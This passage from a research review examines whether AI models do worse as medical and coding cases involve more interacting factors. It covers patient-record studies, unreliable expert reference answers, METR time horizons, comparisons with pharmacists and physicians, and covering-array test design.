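Results for two and three repositories also fit accumulation. On the full set of 120 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success on whole tasks fell from 43.0% with two repositories to 38.5% with three. Wang and colleagues suggest that coordination may become harder as repositories are added, but success on individual repositories rose slightly, from 63.1% to 66.7%. If the outcomes in each repository were independent, those rates would make whole-task success fall further, from about 40% to 30%. With only 13 three-repository tasks, the observed decline could also be due to chance.

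## Real patient records grouped by complexity

Researchers can group real patients by the number of drugs they take or conditions they have, much as they group code changes by size. Real patients' records contain combinations of problems that actually occur, along with the usual gaps and irrelevant entries. But patients on many drugs also tend to be older and sicker, so a system could do worse on them for several reasons.

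Three studies grouped real patient records by complexity, though they used the records to different degrees. Normand and colleagues gave a model each patient's coded medical history. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) copied drug lists and kidney results from a German hospital into a short standard prompt. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026) used lists of diagnoses that doctors at a Swiss hospital had written in their own words.

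| | Medication review | Kidney dosing | Illness scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 277 | 100 | 200 |
| Real information in the prompt | Coded history, including drugs, diagnoses and test results | Drugs, doses and kidney function | Diagnoses and age group |
| Measure of complexity | Age, drug count and condition count | Drug count | Severity of illness |
| Source of the right answers | One clinician, who saw the model's output | Dosing database and official product information | Consensus of three raters |

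### Medication reviews for 277 patients

Normand and colleagues had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults and chose 300 of them. Of these, 200 were the high-risk patients and their matches described earlier. The other 100 met no indicator of unsafe prescribing, and the team picked 50 whom the system had flagged as needing a change and 50 whom it had not. They excluded 23 of the 300 because of poor data.

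The system was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and it had no access to drug databases or guidelines. It had to list each patient's medication problems and propose what to do. A clinician then read the record alongside the system's output, marked each problem as correct or incorrect, noted any that were missing, and judged the proposed action.

The clinician found a problem in 206 of the 277 patients, and the system flagged all 206. It listed exactly the right problems for 121 of them, and for 71 of those 121 it also proposed a fully correct action. It correctly found nothing to change for 59 of the other 71 patients, who had no problem. The system was therefore fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). The gap between detecting a problem and giving a complete answer resembles the single-answer gap in simulated patients.

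The system was fully correct for 46.9% of patients in a sample with unusually many difficult cases. It was fully correct for 34% of patients with a problem and 83% of those without one. The team estimates that about 41.5% of the wider population has a problem, and that the system would correctly clear 92.3% of everyone else. On those figures, it would be fully correct for about 68% of the population, or more if typical patients have simpler problems than those in the sample.

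The perfect detection rate is also probably overstated. When the researchers ran the system again, it flagged 37% of the patients it had originally cleared, yet the clinician had found no problem in any of them. Judged against the clinician's answers, a new run would be right about whether a patient had a problem 87.8% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw. This suggests anchoring, in which seeing the system's answers made the clinician more likely to agree with them.

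### Age, drugs and conditions together

The researchers combined the clinician's marks into a score from 0 to 1 for each patient. The average was 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions, and all three correlations were between −0.25 and −0.28.

In a regression that estimated the effect of each measure with the other two held constant, none of the three had a statistically significant effect, although drug count came close. The measures overlap so much that few patients differ in only one of them, and a sample of 277 is too small to separate their effects. Normand and colleagues suggest that all three reflect a single underlying complexity. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a separate effect of drug count that the study was too small to detect.

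Together, the three measures explain only 10% of the variation in scores. They can therefore predict a difference between the averages of large groups, but are little help in predicting whether a particular patient's review will be good. Some of the remaining variation is chance. Over ten runs on the same patient, the best and worst scores from an automated version of the scoring differed by 0.55 on average. Simple counts may also miss what makes a patient difficult, because four drugs that include a dangerous pair can be harder to review than fifteen in a stable combination.

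The scoring rule may have produced part of the decline. For a patient without a problem, the system scores 1 if it recommends no change and 0 if it raises a false alarm, and its average for these patients is about 0.83. For a patient with a problem, it can lose marks for missing problems, flagging ones that don't exist, or recommending imperfect actions. If patients on few drugs are more often free of problems, the system could score higher on them even if it handled every kind of problem equally well. Recalculating the decline for only the 206 patients with a problem would reduce this effect.

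The score also can't distinguish accumulation from interference. It gives partial credit, but missing one problem loses as many marks as missing several, so a model has more chances to lose those marks on a patient with more problems. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need the success rate on individual problems at each drug count.

### Guidelines applied one at a time

One of the failures involved a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker. The system treated the missing drugs as omissions and recommended restarting all four. That might have been right for a younger, stronger patient, but the clinician considered stopping them appropriate end-of-life planning.

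Her frailty changed the right decision about all four drugs, so the system got four recommendations wrong by overlooking its significance. The prompt listed preventive drugs for very frail patients among the matters that need no intervention. The system either failed to apply that rule or did not class her as frail enough for it.

The researchers identified 178 failures in 148 patients. They classed 25 as factual errors, such as the claim that the heart drug Monomil XL contains clopidogrel. The other 153, about six times as many, were errors of context. Most of the failures would have caused no more than mild harm if a doctor had followed the advice.

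The ratio depends on how one classifies the errors. Thirty of the context errors were misunderstandings of British medical practice. In one, the system recommended stopping one of a woman's two ramipril prescriptions as a duplicate, although she needed both tablet strengths to reach her intended dose of 3.75 mg. Nine more were missed safety concerns, such as a patient taking methotrexate without folic acid. Both groups could count as gaps in knowledge, which would bring the ratio below two to one. Also, not every context error results from complexity, since the ramipril mistake involved only two prescriptions.

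### Dosing advice for 100 older patients

Barbonus and colleagues tested whether chatbots could adjust doses for patients whose kidneys clear drugs slowly. The patients had left a geriatric rehabilitation ward in 2023 and took an average of 11.4 drugs. Each prompt gave a patient's kidney function and the name, dose and frequency of every drug. In October 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Scite about each case in German and English on two occasions, which produced 1,600 answers.

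The researchers grouped the patients into those taking 5–9 drugs (33 patients), 10–14 drugs (46) and at least 15 (21). Answers generally got worse as the number of drugs rose, but they report a statistically significant decline only for Scite, with a correlation of −0.24. Copilot's English answers were best for the shortest drug lists and worst for the middle group. Possible harm rose significantly with drug count for three of the chatbots, but only in German.

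This is weak evidence of a decline. Four chatbots in two languages give eight tests, and eight independent tests would produce at least one result as strong as Scite's about 15% of the time even if drug count had no effect. The score also measures more than dosing, since 8 of its 21 points are for giving suitable references. One pharmacist marked the answers and knew which chatbot had written each one.

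Worse kidney function was more consistently linked to worse answers, with significant correlations for three of the four chatbots. A patient with failing kidneys probably takes more drugs that need a new dose, so the number of necessary adjustments may matter more than the total number of drugs. The groups with more drugs also had slightly worse kidney function on average, which could explain some of the apparent effect of drug count.

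Barbonus and colleagues suggest splitting long drug lists into separate queries. This would also help test for a load effect, because better advice about the same drug in a shorter query would be evidence of one. But they note that splitting the list would prevent the chatbot from checking for interactions between drugs in different queries.

### Scoring the illnesses of 200 patients

The Charlson Comorbidity Index estimates a patient's risk of death by adding points for 17 categories of disease. Borcard and colleagues used a version that also adds points for age. They chose 50 patients from each of four classes that anaesthetists use to describe general health, from class I (healthy) to class IV (life-threatening illness). An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the score three human raters had agreed on.

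The study tested 17 models. The table below covers the best commercial model and the best open one, each with and without written guidelines. The last row shows agreement between the raters before they reached a consensus, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III | Class IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 86–92% | 60–62% | 34–46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98–100% | 86–92% | 66–68% | 36–56% |
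| Agreement between raters | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Errors accumulating across diseases could alone explain a drop this large. If a patient had five relevant diseases and a model scored each correctly 86% of the time, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. But the classes measure severity, not the number of diseases, and their patients also differ in age. Forty-three of the 50 patients in class I were under 50, compared with two in class IV.

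The raters then reviewed each disagreement with these two models. Depending on the model and prompt, they upheld their own consensus in 43–61% of cases and decided the model was right in 16–33%. The remaining 23–33% had no definite answer. For example, some lists mentioned kidney disease without its stage, which determines whether the disease adds any points.

The review confirmed only 22 of the 51 apparent errors GPT-5 made without guidelines. GPT-5's accuracy had seemed to fall by 41 points, from 95% in classes I and II to 54% in classes III and IV. At most five of the confirmed errors were in the two healthier classes, because GPT-5 disagreed with the consensus on only five patients there. Counting only confirmed errors, the drop is between 12 and 22 points. GPT-5 did get worse with sicker patients, but at least 19 points of the apparent decline came from cases where the reference answer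 was wrong or uncertain.

These figures are approximate because the raters were reviewing their own decisions and knew which answers came from the model. They also didn't review cases where the model agreed with them, some of which may have been wrong or ambiguous. Borcard and colleagues conclude that poor records limit performance more than the models' reasoning does. Their error counts give this little support, since 42–58% of the disagreements involved mistakes in applying the index's rules and 22–32% came from incomplete lists.

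### What real records add

Real records contain complications that an experiment's designer might not think to include. In the medication study, a 95-year-old man appeared to be taking two ACE inhibitors, but one was a temporary substitute during a shortage of the other. A woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her list because a hospital supplied it. Simulated patients built by combining textbook diseases would rarely test whether a system can recognize such situations.

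Researchers can't change one thing at a time in real records. A patient with more drugs may also have a longer history, more missing information and more problems to find. Adjusting for age and number of conditions can't remove differences that nobody measured. With synthetic records, Pator could separate the effect of a long history from that of a long drug list.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

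Suppose a yes-or-no question has a true answer, which the system gets right with probability s. The reference answer, which the evaluator uses for marking, is right with probability r. If their errors are independent, then

measured accuracy = s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time will score 90% against perfect reference answers. Against reference answers that are right 80% of the time, it will score only 74% if the errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases, and both are wrong, and therefore agree, in another 2%. If reference answers are less reliable for complex patients, a system that is equally good with every patient will appear to do worse on the complex ones.

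The effect grows when a case needs several judgements. If a reference answer has eight parts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, even a flawless system will match all eight only 66% of the time.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2026) measured a similar effect in chest X-rays. Five radiologists judged whether each X-ray showed particular abnormalities, and the majority view became the reference answer. Three other radiologists matched it about 95% of the time when the first five were unanimous, but only 63% when they split three to two. Some of those images were probably harder to read, but 63% is close to the 60% expected if the new radiologists were as divided as the first five.

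The medication study gives further reason to doubt the reference answers for complex patients. The team first tried to use later drug changes in the records to identify who had needed one. But patients' drugs changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews that had recorded a problem and 30.2% of reviews that had not, so the changes could not serve this purpose. The prescribing indicators were also unreliable. Two of the ten contained programming errors, and the clinician disagreed with the other eight in 22 of 73 cases. Having the clinician decide solved some of these problems, but with only one clinician, the study could not measure how often experts would disagree.

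Some disagreement between doctors comes from missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed how doctors graded chatbot answers to medical questions. Two or more doctors graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so adding details such as the stage of a patient's kidney disease would probably resolve only some disagreements.

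Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how strongly experts agree on the answer. If success still falls as complexity rises among patients with well-established reference answers, unreliable reference answers cannot be the main cause. But among complex patients, experts may agree most often on the easier cases, so excluding all disputed cases could hide a real decline.

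## How newer models and people compare as cases grow

One objection is that people, like AI systems, may do worse as cases grow, since doctors disagree most about complicated patients. Another is that the problem is disappearing, because many of the failures described so far come from small or old models.

### Larger models and models that reason

Performance on some tasks already declines less as cases grow. Llama 3.3 70B listed patients' drugs almost perfectly where smaller models failed, and the half-life of OpenAI's models rose from two constraints with GPT-5.2 to seven with GPT-5.5.

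*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) compared models on questions that join two steps, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year. The table shows how often a model failed the joined question after getting both steps right separately. These percentages leave out questions where the model failed a step, so they are higher than the compositionality gap defined earlier, which divides by all questions.

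| Models compared | Smaller, or without reasoning | Larger, or with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning made a large difference for o4-mini, although OpenAI has not published enough about the model to show why. Reasoning doesn't help with every kind of problem, however. In AgentCoMa, which combines a common-sense choice with an arithmetic problem, reasoning models had about as large a gap as other models.

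An 18% failure rate would still matter in longer problems. If o4-mini had an independent 18% chance of failing at each join, it would correctly answer a question linking five known facts 45% of the time. GPT-4o, at its own failure rate, would do so 7% of the time. The experiment has only two-step questions, so it can't show whether failures accumulate this way.

Part of the gap may come from the main prompts, which gave ten examples of inputs and answers without stating the rule. In one example, the input is *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and the answer is 1971, the year its author was born. A model could easily mistake such answers for publication years.

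The study also gives a reason to doubt that better knowledge of the parts is enough. Across 18 tasks, the second-smallest Llama model's success rate on both steps did not correlate with its success rate on the whole task. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside this model and found that it only sometimes worked out the intermediate answer. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they could find no trace of the director. The model seems to have linked the film directly to the year, which turns two factors into one. Newer models may have learned more of these direct links, but a link between two familiar facts would not help with an unfamiliar pair. The study did not test how well direct links or working through the intermediate answer carry over to new combinations.

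### What a 27-hour task requires

Much stronger evidence of improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, the time people with relevant expertise typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

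A programmer who spends 27 hours on a task makes many decisions that depend on one another. A data format chosen in the first hour limits what the code can do in the tenth, and a late change to one function can break finished work. Suppose a task has 100 such decisions, and all must be right by the end. If errors are independent, a model needs a 99.3% chance of getting each one right to succeed half the time. A model that could not handle more than a few interacting factors would almost never finish.

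The horizon is weaker evidence about how accurately a model handles each factor the first time. An agent can run its program, see a test fail and fix the mistake, so only errors that remain at the end count. Human time also doesn't measure the number of factors, since the 27 hours could go into hundreds of similar edits or one obscure bug.

Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

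The figure of 27 hours is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the earlier example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and had often guessed how long they would take a human. It has since added longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

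METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

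### Success half the time

A 50% threshold is useful for comparing models because it is easier to estimate than a very high or very low one. But few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. The length of task that a model can do reliably depends on how quickly its success rate rises as tasks get shorter.

If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, then for a task of T hours and a horizon of H hours,

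success = 0.5^(T/H)

This is the product baseline with hours in place of factors. Real results have fallen short of it on short tasks. METR's estimates for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The formula would have predicted 44 minutes at 80%. Differences between tasks could explain this, because some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to length. An S-shaped curve allows for such differences:

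success = 1 ÷ (1 + (T/H)ᵇ)

GPT-5's two figures give b a value of about 0.81. The table applies both formulas to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate required | Longest task, with a constant failure rate | Longest task, with a curve like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

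The last column is speculative, since newer models may have a differently shaped curve and two points are weak evidence of what happens at 99%. Still, it shows that a model with a 27-hour horizon can be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

AI agents seem to do worse on work inside AI companies than either curve predicts. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the curves predict success rates between 83% and 95%. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks of that length that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. The agents may not have had a 27-hour horizon, but a model would need a horizon of only a few hours to succeed 46% of the time on METR's two-to-four-hour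 tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at 80% success and calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. These ratios are uncertain because the longer horizons are estimated from a general index of AI capability rather than measured on METR's tasks, and because some of the tasks that employees give an agent may be impossible.

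### Answers that a program can check

A program can check the answers to most of METR's long tasks, which helps models in two ways. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, and an agent can often find its own mistakes while it works. A pharmacist's review offers neither advantage, since no test fails if an agent overlooks the danger of taking ibuprofen with two blood-pressure drugs.

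Progress does seem uneven in this way. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may have sped up less on work without checkable answers. METR's update also included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models are improving here too. According to Faisal, METR's staff rated every model's attempts "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but placed Claude Opus 5.5 on the borderline.

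The newest models still fall short on at least some complete pieces of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from work at Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Complexity may not be the reason, because real tasks can also require unfamiliar knowledge or a sense of what a colleague wants.

An evaluator would need to break down results by factor count to find out whether Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 still do worse as factors are added. Results for slightly older models are mixed. GPT-5.6, with little or no reasoning, did much worse on simulated patients as conditions were added, but GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, did no worse overall when handling several repositories at once.

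If horizons keep doubling, the decline on any fixed set of cases should shrink quickly. If each model's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would fail 19% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 54-hour horizon would fail 10%. But people will probably give more capable models longer and more complicated work, so a benchmark could go on overstating success by a similar amount even as models improve.

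### How many variables people can combine

The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested the limits of people in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They recruited 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with the kind of data in the test. Each problem had a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic and an incomplete description of the graph. The participants chose the words that made the description match it.

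A graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. That is an interaction between two variables. A third variable, such as icing, might change that difference between carrot and chocolate, and a fourth might change the effect of the icing.

Every variable had two possible values, so each added variable doubled the number of bars. To control for this, Halford and colleagues compared one interaction with two simpler ones that had the same total number of bars and a similar amount of text. A four-way interaction has 16 bars, as do two three-way interactions together. This separates interaction order from the amount of information, which few of the tests on AI models do.

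Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. UQ News (2005), published by Halford's university, quotes a comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

The limit applies to variables that a person has to consider all at once. A pharmacist can still review eight drugs, because most of the work is separate judgements about one drug or one pair. The danger of combining ibuprofen with two blood-pressure drugs has an interaction order of three, which is within the limit, and a pharmacist can also learn it as a single warning. People make mistakes on long lists because each item is another chance to miss something, not because they reach this limit.

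### Pharmacists and physicians on the same cases

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, gave 27 Chinese hospital pharmacists and various language models the same 100 questions about reviewing prescriptions. The pharmacists had two hours and no reference books. Some questions had one correct option out of five. Others had several, and an answer was right only if it included every correct option and no others. Short-answer questions required identifying what was wrong with a prescription and suggesting what to do. The table gives the range across three ranks of pharmacist.

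| Type of question | Number | Best model | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 51 | 94% | 83–90% |
| Several correct options | 10 | 80% | 20–23% |
| Short answer (score out of 100) | 39 | 43 | 25–32 |

Both the models and the pharmacists did worse when a question had several correct options, but the pharmacists' success rate fell much further. Errors adding up across options could produce drops of this size. If its errors are independent, a model needs to judge each option correctly about 96% of the time to get all five right 80% of the time. Under the same assumption, the pharmacists' results correspond to about 75% accuracy per option.

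The comparison somewhat favors the models. Each row shows a different model, chosen after the fact from many because it scored best, and 80% on ten questions is only eight right answers. The best model scored 64% on a larger set of 230 questions with several correct options, which the pharmacists did not take. All the questions came from pharmacists' training textbooks, which the models may have seen in training. The pharmacists would also normally be able to look things up, and many specialize in one area of medicine.

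Even so, the ranking seems to have changed quickly. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 scored 5.23 out of 10 on prescription review and pharmacists scored 9.90. The two studies used different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. The models in the newer study date from late 2024 to mid-2025, and later ones would probably do better.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a test of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and the physicians could use reference materials.

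| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |

Only the physicians did worse on the very hard cases. This is good evidence that a strong AI system can stay accurate on cases where people become less accurate, but it doesn't test the effect of the number of factors in a case. A case can be hard because the disease is rare, even if nothing else is wrong with the patient. Hospitals would also send many such patients to specialists, who might do much better than generalists.

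### A high score and a wrong ranking

A benchmark can overestimate AI by giving a system a score higher than its success rate in real work, or by ranking it above people who would do that work better. The pharmacists' results show that the score can be misleading even when the ranking is right. A model's score of 94% on the single-answer questions would be a poor guide to how well it writes a prescription review, since no model averaged more than 43 out of 100 on those. But the best models scored higher than the pharmacists on both.

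Accumulation alone cannot reverse a ranking. If an AI system handles each factor correctly more often than a person does, and neither shows a load effect, the system's product baseline is higher at every factor count. A reversal requires something that affects the system more than the person, such as a load effect or missed interactions. The table uses invented numbers for a system that gets 97% of single factors right and a person who gets 94%. In the last column, each added factor lowers the system's per-factor success by 1% of its value.

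| Factor count | Person | AI, no load effect | AI, with load effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 88.5% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 61.0% | 78.4% | 44.6% |

Without the load effect, a single-factor benchmark overstates the system's success on eight-factor cases by almost 19 points, but the system is still the better choice. When the load effect is included, the person starts to outperform the system at five factors, and a single-factor benchmark would not show this.

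AgentCoMa shows that testing the parts of a problem separately can hide a difference between models and people. Both were about equally good at the parts, but people did far better on the combined problems. The models tested were open models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

Which kind of error matters depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between an AI system and a pharmacist for the same job needs to know which performs better, but to decide whether anyone should check the system's work, it needs to know how often the system will be wrong on the hospital's patients. If the system scores 43 and a pharmacist scores 32, that doesn't mean the system is safe to use unchecked.

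## How to choose which combinations to test

A hospital cannot test an AI system on every drug list its patients might have. If a patient may or may not take each of ten drugs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and a pharmacist would have to work out the right answer for each. Ten lists of one drug each would be easy to check, but they would not test how the system handles two drugs together. Software testers often compromise with a small set of tests that includes every pair of input values.

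### Covering every pair

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of a chosen number of factors at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives a small example for three on-off switches. Here is the same array with three drugs instead of switches.

| Patient | Ibuprofen | Lisinopril | Hydrochlorothiazide |
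|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The array is correct if, for any two drugs, it includes a patient who takes neither, one who takes only the first, one who takes only the second, and one who takes both. For ibuprofen and lisinopril, patient 1 takes neither, patient 3 takes only ibuprofen, patient 2 takes only lisinopril, and patient 4 takes both. The other two pairs also work, so four patients cover every combination of any two drugs, while testing every combination of all three would take eight.

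But no patient takes the dangerous combination of all three drugs, so a system that can't recognize it could still pass all four tests. Swapping every "yes" and "no" gives another array that covers all the pairs, and in that array patient 1 takes all three drugs.

The reduction in tests is larger with ten drugs. They form 45 pairs with four possible settings each, and six lists are enough to cover all 180 settings. One list is empty, and each drug appears on three of the other five. There are exactly ten ways to choose three lists out of five, so every drug can have a different set. Any two drugs share a list, because three and three add up to more than five. Each also appears on a list without the other, because their sets of three differ. The empty list covers the case with neither drug.

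The five lists have six drugs each and together include only 90 of the 120 possible groups of three, so some dangerous three-drug combinations could go untested. Kuhn and colleagues give an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten factors. The number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of factors that must be covered together, but slowly with the total number of factors. For 34 yes-or-no factors, which have 17 billion possible combinations, 33 tests cover every three-factor combination.

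The same idea can describe an existing benchmark by its combinatorial coverage, which is the share of possible combinations of a given order that appear in it. The four patients in the table cover all 12 settings of pairs but only four of the eight settings of all three drugs, so their coverage is 100% for pairs and 50% for triples. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source programs and found that coverage was a valid predictor of how well a set detects faults.

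### How many factors it takes to break a program

Covering pairs is a good strategy only if most failures depend on one or two factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system to see how many conditions each failure required. For example, a program that fails only when pressure is low and volume is high has a two-factor failure. The paper compared its results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide added two more systems.

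| System | One factor | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted errors) | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 5 |

Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests that cover all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", but notes that they cannot guarantee finding every defect.

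Testing only pairs would have missed between 3% and 47% of the failures in the table. The maximum of six is uncertain because the data include only failures that somebody noticed and described, and a failure that needs eight unusual conditions may never come up. Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices had enough detail to count the conditions. The true maximum for the browser and server may be below six, because some of their reports were ambiguous and the researchers counted every condition that might have mattered.

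The rule probably reflects how people write programs. The 2010 guide analysed 7,685 conditions in aircraft software, such as "if the altitude is zero", and found that 74% depended on one variable and 94% on no more than two. The other 6% depended on three or more, but in four of the six systems, 24–47% of failures involved at least three factors, so simple conditions are only part of the explanation.

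### Whether the rule carries over to language models

A language model has no such list of conditions, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on only a few factors. Its errors also vary from one attempt to the next. For this reason, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) warns that testing each combination once may not be enough. If a model overlooks the problem with iron and levothyroxine 30% of the time, a single test will miss the weakness 70% of the time. A tester would need nine attempts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

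A load effect is harder to deal with. Suppose a model makes mistakes on any list of more than eight drugs, whichever drugs they are. The six-list array would not reveal this, because its longest list has six drugs. Reversing every "yes" and "no" gives six more lists, one with all ten drugs and five with four drugs each. Running both sets would cover every pair at least twice and show whether success falls as lists get longer.

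In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested how well covering arrays find failures in AI models. Four small open models answered 1,500 questions about images. The researchers altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, so pairing an image change with a question change gave 400 combinations per question. The changes were not meant to alter the right answer, so failures show interference rather than missed interactions.

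Of the questions that the two Qwen models in the test answered correctly under all 40 single changes, they got 26–29% wrong under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations.

| How to choose 25 combinations | Share of vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43–44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53–57% |
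| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often defeated other models first | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice but did not beat the simple rule of testing the strongest changes first. They treated the type and strength of each change as separate factors, four in all. An array of this kind guarantees that blur is tested together with typing errors, but possibly only when both are mild. Likewise, an array of drug lists that treats doses as separate factors could pair ibuprofen with lisinopril only at low doses. Testing every combination of the four factors would have required all 400 tests.

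The failures were fairly repeatable. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failures, about 90% occurred again, while fewer than 1% of matched successes became failures. However, the models always chose the most likely next token, and models that pick tokens at random, as many do in ordinary use, would probably vary more.

Evaluators can also try to predict the results of larger combinations. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) describe a system in *TESTIFAI* that runs every test with one or two changes, then uses a small statistical model to predict success with three or four. They tested it on four image tasks and one language task, in which a model judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The average error over groups of tests was under 7%, but it reached about 11 percentage points for one group of severe three-way combinations.

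Their simplest prediction multiplies the success rates under each change, as the product baseline does for factors. This is accurate only if the model is almost always right on unaltered inputs. The language model was right on 91.2% of unaltered questions. Applying two harmless edits together would leave its accuracy at 91.2%, but multiplying would predict 83.2% because it counts the original errors twice.

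Arif and colleagues also suggest that if each pair among three changes is independent, all three are probably independent together. The example of ibuprofen and the two blood-pressure drugs shows why that assumption is risky. The researchers acknowledge this limit and found that adding some three-way tests improved the predictions.

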